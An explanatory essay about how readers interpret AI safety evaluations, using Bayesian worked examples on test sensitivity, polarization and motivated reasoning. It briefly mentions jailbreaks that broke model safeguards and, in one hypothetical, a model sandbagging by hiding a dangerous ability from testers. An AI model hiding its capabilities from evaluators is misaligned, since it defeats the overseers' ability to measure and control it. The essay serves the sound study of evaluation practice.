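Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, written for business readers, concluded more broadly from the Sonnet and o1 tests that even the most advanced systems can be misused. The evidence is much stronger for Sonnet, because the institutes published no tests of o1's safeguards.

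Reassured and worried readers largely agreed on the facts but focused on different parts of the report. The reassured readers took comfort from the hacking tests, which produced mostly null results, while the others worried about the safeguard tests, which found the weakness they were designed to detect.

### The case for reassurance

Reassured readers argue that experts looked for dangerous abilities and found little that public models could not already do, and that the predicted harms have been slow to appear. Anthropic relied partly on this kind of argument in 2026, when it cited the thousands of hours testers had spent on Fable without finding a universal jailbreak. The sceptics in the 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues were already confident that evaluators would find nothing by 2030, so a null result would barely have changed their estimates.

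There are good reasons to take the testers seriously. NIST describes them as expert engineers, scientists and specialists. In CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark calls third-party testing "a really important part of the AI ecosystem", and government institutes also have access to national security information. The British testers also gave Sonnet hints on three hacking tasks, and it still failed.

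A relative null result, which finds that a model is only about as good as public ones, is less reassuring because small improvements add up. Suppose each of eight successive models is 10% better than the last, a difference small enough for testers to attribute to chance. Every test would give a relative null result, but the eighth model would be more than twice as good as the one before the series began. Testers can detect the total improvement by also comparing each new model with a fixed older one.

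The slow arrival of predicted harms is good evidence about common harms but poor evidence about rare ones. If AI had made ordinary fraud ten times easier, crime figures would probably show it within a few years. But by Righetti's estimates, substantial help from AI would raise the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone-wolf attack only from 0.15% to 1.05%, so almost every year would pass without one even with that help. A reader who thinks there is a 10% chance that models already give this much help should lower that estimate only to 9.9% after one quiet year, and to 9.2% after ten.

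### The case for worry

Worried readers reply that the tests could not have found what matters most. The forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* made this objection about the UK institute's earlier test of the model's first version. Its author inferred from Anthropic's model card that the institute had only the shallowest kind of access, whereas Google DeepMind had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. The author thought testers with shallow access could easily miss a dangerous ability that users would eventually bring out with more time and better techniques. Barnett and Thiergart went further, arguing that a test that fails to find a dangerous ability can never set an upper limit on what a model can do.

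Worried readers also care more about the trend than about any one model. UK AISI reported rapid gains in every field it had tested, with some abilities doubling every eight months. To someone who expects this to continue, it matters little whether o1 was slightly better or worse than o1-preview. Later hacking results have supported this view, with a model completing a whole simulated attack on a corporate network about 16 months after the o1 report.

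The worried reading can make test results irrelevant, because after any null result someone could say that testers always miss things and that the next model will be more dangerous anyway. The argument is much stronger when it points to a specific flaw that testers could fix, as the forum post did.

### The case for narrow claims

A third view is that a test result shows only what was tested, for example whether a model could solve particular challenges with particular software in a set number of attempts. The institutes took this view when they declined to say whether either model was safe, and the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case took it too.

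This is the most accurate description of what the 2024 tests showed, but it does not resolve the disagreement. A hospital deciding how much to spend on network security needs an estimate of the danger. If the testers decline to give one, the hospital has to combine their scores with its own assumptions about how good the tests were and how many people want to attack it. Reassured and worried readers disagree mainly about those assumptions.

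### The same result with different assumptions

Suppose two readers want to know whether a new model can break into a small company's network by itself. Before seeing the test result, Reader A thinks the probability is 5% and Reader B thinks it is 30%. Reader A trusts the test and assumes its sensitivity is 90%, while Reader B assumes it is only 10%. Both assume a false-alarm rate of 5% and apply Bayes' rule correctly.

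| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 5% | 30% |
| Assumed sensitivity | 90% | 10% |
| Estimate after a null result | 0.6% | 28.9% |
| Estimate after a positive result | 49% | 46% |

The null result widens the gap between their estimates from 25 percentage points to 28. B's estimate was six times A's and is now about 50 times A's. Each may find the other's reaction absurd, because B seems to have ignored the evidence and A seems to have accepted it without question.

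A positive result would have brought A and B almost into agreement, with A slightly more worried, because even B thinks that a dangerous model is twice as likely as a harmless one to test positive. So the gap between them after a null result does not mean that they are incapable of agreeing.

More null results from the same test would do little to bring A's and B's estimates closer together, but information about the test's sensitivity would do much more. If B learned that the sensitivity was 90%, B's estimate after the null result would fall from 28.9% to 4.3%, and if A learned that it was only 10%, A's would rise from 0.6% to 4.7%. Testers could supply this information by reporting how often they find planted abilities.

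### When a null result discredits the test

A and B each had a fixed opinion of the test. Most readers are unsure how good a test is, and its result can change their opinion of the test as well as their estimate of the risk. For example, if a metal detector stays silent over a spot where you are sure you buried a coin, you will probably conclude that the detector is broken.

Suppose a reader is 90% sure that a model is dangerous and thinks the test is equally likely to have a sensitivity of 90% or 10%. The false-alarm rate is again 5%. There are four possibilities:

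| | Probability before the test | Chance of a null result | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model, good test | 45% | 10% | 4.5% |
| Dangerous model, poor test | 45% | 90% | 40.5% |
| Harmless model, good test | 5% | 95% | 4.75% |
| Harmless model, poor test | 5% | 95% | 4.75% |

The last column adds up to 54.5%, the overall chance of a null result. The model is dangerous in 45 of those 54.5 points, so the reader ends up 83% sure that the model is dangerous. The test is good in 9.25 of the 54.5 points, so the reader's confidence in it falls from 50% to 17%.

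A reader who starts with the same doubts about the test but puts the danger at 5% lowers that estimate to 2.7%, while their confidence in the test hardly changes, from 50% to 49%. The two readers now disagree about the test only because they started with different estimates of the danger. Reader B's distrust of tests could have developed this way.

The loss of confidence makes later results less useful. A second null result would lower the worried reader's estimate only from 83% to 80%, even if the test's errors were independent. If the reader had known from the start that the sensitivity was 50%, the first null result would still have lowered the estimate to 83%, but the second would have lowered it to 71%.

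Reassured readers can discount an alarm by the same logic. A reader might start with a 5% estimate that the model has a dangerous capability, trust that the test detects such a capability 90% of the time, and think the test's false-alarm rate is equally likely to be 5% or 50%. After a positive result, this reader would put the chance that the model has the capability at only 15% and be 85% sure that the false-alarm rate is 50%.

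### When opposite movements make sense

Belief polarization occurs when people who disagree see the same evidence and both become more confident. In a 1979 experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies with conflicting findings about whether it deters crime. Each side became more convinced that it had been right. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) showed that this response can be rational, although many researchers had taken it as proof of irrationality.

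A and B both lowered their estimates, which Jern and colleagues call parallel updating, not polarization. If people agree on how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis, it must move them all in the same direction. They can move in opposite directions if they disagree about something else that also affects the evidence. For example, two people glance at an unfinished chess game and see that white is winning. If one thinks Smith is playing white and the other thinks Jones is, they will draw opposite conclusions about who is the better player.

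Benoît and Dubra (2019), in *Apparent Bias*, worked out exactly when the same evidence can move two people in opposite directions. They assume that people agree on how likely the evidence is under each combination of answers to the main question and a side issue, but may disagree about the side issue. The evidence must then be "equivocal" or "unbalanced". Equivocal evidence is good news or bad news depending on the side issue. Unbalanced evidence is more likely under one answer to the side issue than under the other, whatever the truth about the main question.

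With the numbers used above, a harmless model is more likely than a dangerous one to produce a plain null result, whether the test is good or poor. So that result should not make anyone more worried.

A reader who suspects sandbagging might object that a dangerous model would hide its ability. Suppose the test flags 10% of dangerous models, because the rest hide their ability, and mistakenly flags 15% of harmless ones. If the reader starts with a 30% estimate that the model is dangerous, a null result should raise it to 31%. But a positive result would then have to lower it to 22%, and few people who suspect sandbagging would be reassured by a positive result.

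Two readers can draw opposite lessons from a mixed report, without either making a mistake, if they disagree about which findings matter most. In the Sonnet report, testers found modest hacking ability and broken safeguards. Suppose that if safeguards matter most, 60% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones would get a report like this, and that if ability matters most, the figures are reversed. A worried reader who starts with a 30% estimate that the model is dangerous, and is 80% sure that safeguards matter most, should raise that estimate to 44%. A reassured reader who starts at 5% and is 80% sure that ability matters most should lower it to 2.8%.

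It is harder to explain why whole groups move apart. Benoît and Dubra discuss an experiment by Scott Plous, whose subjects read about a false alarm that put American nuclear forces on heightened alert for three minutes. Supporters of nuclear deterrence became more convinced that it was safe, because the safeguards had worked, while opponents became more convinced that it was dangerous, because the system had failed in the first place. Most of the subjects already knew about the incident. People who thought safeguards mattered most may have become supporters because of earlier events like this one, so another would push them further.

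If this is right, the public is most likely to polarize when new evidence resembles the old, and people with strong opinions should move apart the most. Experts who disagree despite knowing the same evidence should be especially likely to polarize. Another mixed report like 2024's would divide people along existing lines, while an unfamiliar kind of evidence would divide them less predictably. Forecasters' predictions moved closer together after they saw the results of Active Site's large uplift trial, but they had also seen one another's predictions.

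Even clear public evidence can increase disagreement if it covers only half of the question. *Diverging Opinions* (Andreoni and Mylovanov, 2012) gives the example of a country deciding whether to help rebels overthrow a dictator. As its citizens learn more about the rebels, their old opinions of the dictator divide them more. In the paper's model, two people who start at 50% and have private information that is right 75% of the time can end up at 75% and 25%. Something similar could happen with AI, since test reports cover models' abilities but not how many people want to misuse them.

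Andreoni and Mylovanov also ran an experiment in which subjects eventually saw all the choices the others in their group had made. This gave them enough information to agree, but a sizable minority still disagreed. On average, subjects gave their own information more than twice the weight of the other five members' information, but they did not discount information they received directly. Testers who want to persuade sceptics may therefore do better to publish transcripts and methods than to report that other experts were satisfied.

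### Evidence of motivated reasoning

Real readers may still be biased. Motivated reasoning, which means processing information in a way that favours what one would like to believe, is hard to detect because a biased person and an honest person with strong prior beliefs can react in the same way.

Thaler (2020) avoided this problem in *The Fake News Effect*. About 1,000 Americans answered factual questions on subjects such as crime and climate change by giving a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. Each then received a message that the true answer was higher, or that it was lower, and judged whether its source was always right or always wrong. Because they considered both directions equally likely, the message gave them no evidence about which kind of source it came from.

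They still rated messages that suited their political party as 9 percentage points more likely to be true. The effect was statistically clear on eight of the nine political topics, and Thaler found it again with new participants a year later. On these topics, people also trusted false messages that reinforced their mistakes more than true ones that corrected them.

Readers may also be biased in where they look for faults. Edwards and Smith (1996) found that people spend longer on arguments that contradict their beliefs, try harder to refute them, and judge them weaker. Readers can easily do this with a test report, because every evaluation has limitations and the institutes listed theirs at length.

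However, the bias may depend on what people are doing. In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, Little and Nunnari (2025) varied the order in which Americans received information about ballot proposals. The order should not affect a rational person's final opinion. It made no difference whether people learned which party supported a proposal before or after reading the arguments.

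When people had to argue for or against a proposal themselves, it did matter whether they learned their side before or after reading the information. Among those who learned it afterward, support for the proposal was about 7% higher in the group told to defend it than in the group told to oppose it. The difference was nearly 12% among those who knew their side from the start. Little and Nunnari suggest that activists and politicians may therefore be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters.

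If the same is true of AI, people who comment on test reports for a living are at particular risk. The Center for AI Policy wanted more oversight, and Anthropic and OpenAI had products to sell. These motives are a reason to check their arguments carefully, but they don't make the arguments wrong.

### How to tell the difference

Researchers could adapt the order test to AI by giving one group of readers a report's methods before its results, giving another group the results first, and then asking everyone how good the report's test was. The two groups' average ratings should match if people reason as Bayes' rule requires, but differ if people go easier on methods once they know they like the result. Comparing each reader's rating before and after the result would be a mistake, because even a rational reader's confidence in a test can change, as it did in the earlier example when it fell from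 50% to 17%.

Another method is to compare how people respond to a fact with how they respond to the same fact presented as a hypothetical. *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?* (Lilley and Wheaton, 2024) did this with political beliefs. According to Little and Nunnari, people changed their views less when the information was real, particularly when it was unwelcome. This is another reason to ask for predictions in advance, and it may help explain why forecasters' estimates of biological risk did not rise as experts had said theirs would.

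A third sign is that the changes of opinion are predictable. The philosopher Kevin Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization* that predictable changes of opinion violate conservation of expected evidence, so standard Bayesian theory counts them as irrational. He argues in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* that people's beliefs often do shift in predictable directions. For example, a graduate choosing between an AI company and a safety nonprofit could probably guess how each job would change their views. Dorst thinks such changes can still be rational, but only under a theory that gives up some standard assumptions.

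### One check for both sides

When someone draws a lesson from a test, readers can ask whether that person said beforehand what result would change their mind, and whether they would have trusted the same test if it had given the opposite result. Readers can ask the same questions about themselves.

There is good evidence that asking people about the opposite result reduces bias. Lord, Lepper and Preston (*Considering the opposite*, 1984) found in two experiments that prompting people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be fair. People had to ask themselves whether they would have judged the research the same way "had exactly the same study produced results on the other side of the issue" (Mind Hacks, *How to overcome bias*, 2017).

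A flaw in an AI test may weaken one result and not the other. Too little time can make testers miss an ability, but it can't make a model succeed at a task that is beyond it. The Center for AI Policy was therefore consistent when it accepted the successful jailbreaks and also warned that limited time might have hidden more. Tasks that are easier than real attacks have the reverse problem, so a reassured reader can reasonably discount a success on them but still take a failure seriously.

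The Center for AI Policy was less clear in advance about its conditions. Its talk of recalls implies that it would give some credit to a model whose safeguards held, but it named no biology or hacking score that would have reassured it. The forum post did better, because it described the flaw before the joint tests took place, and the comparison with DeepMind showed what better access would look like.

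On the reassured side, OpenAI had a rule for o1. It could release only models that scored "medium" or below for risk after safety measures, and could develop further only those that scored "high" or below. The rule was a clear promise about what a bad result would change, although OpenAI did the scoring itself. Anthropic's record on Fable is mixed. It had said at launch that some jailbreak was probably unavoidable, so this was not an excuse made up after Amazon found one. But it proposed a scale for deciding which jailbreaks matter only after the government had shut the model down.

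The concerned and sceptical groups in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues came closest to passing, because they wrote down in 2023 how much particular findings would change their estimates of AI risk. A government institute could make this routine by publishing its methods a week before its results and inviting companies and critics to state the sensitivity and false-alarm rate they assume. Anyone could then calculate how much the results should change each group's estimate.
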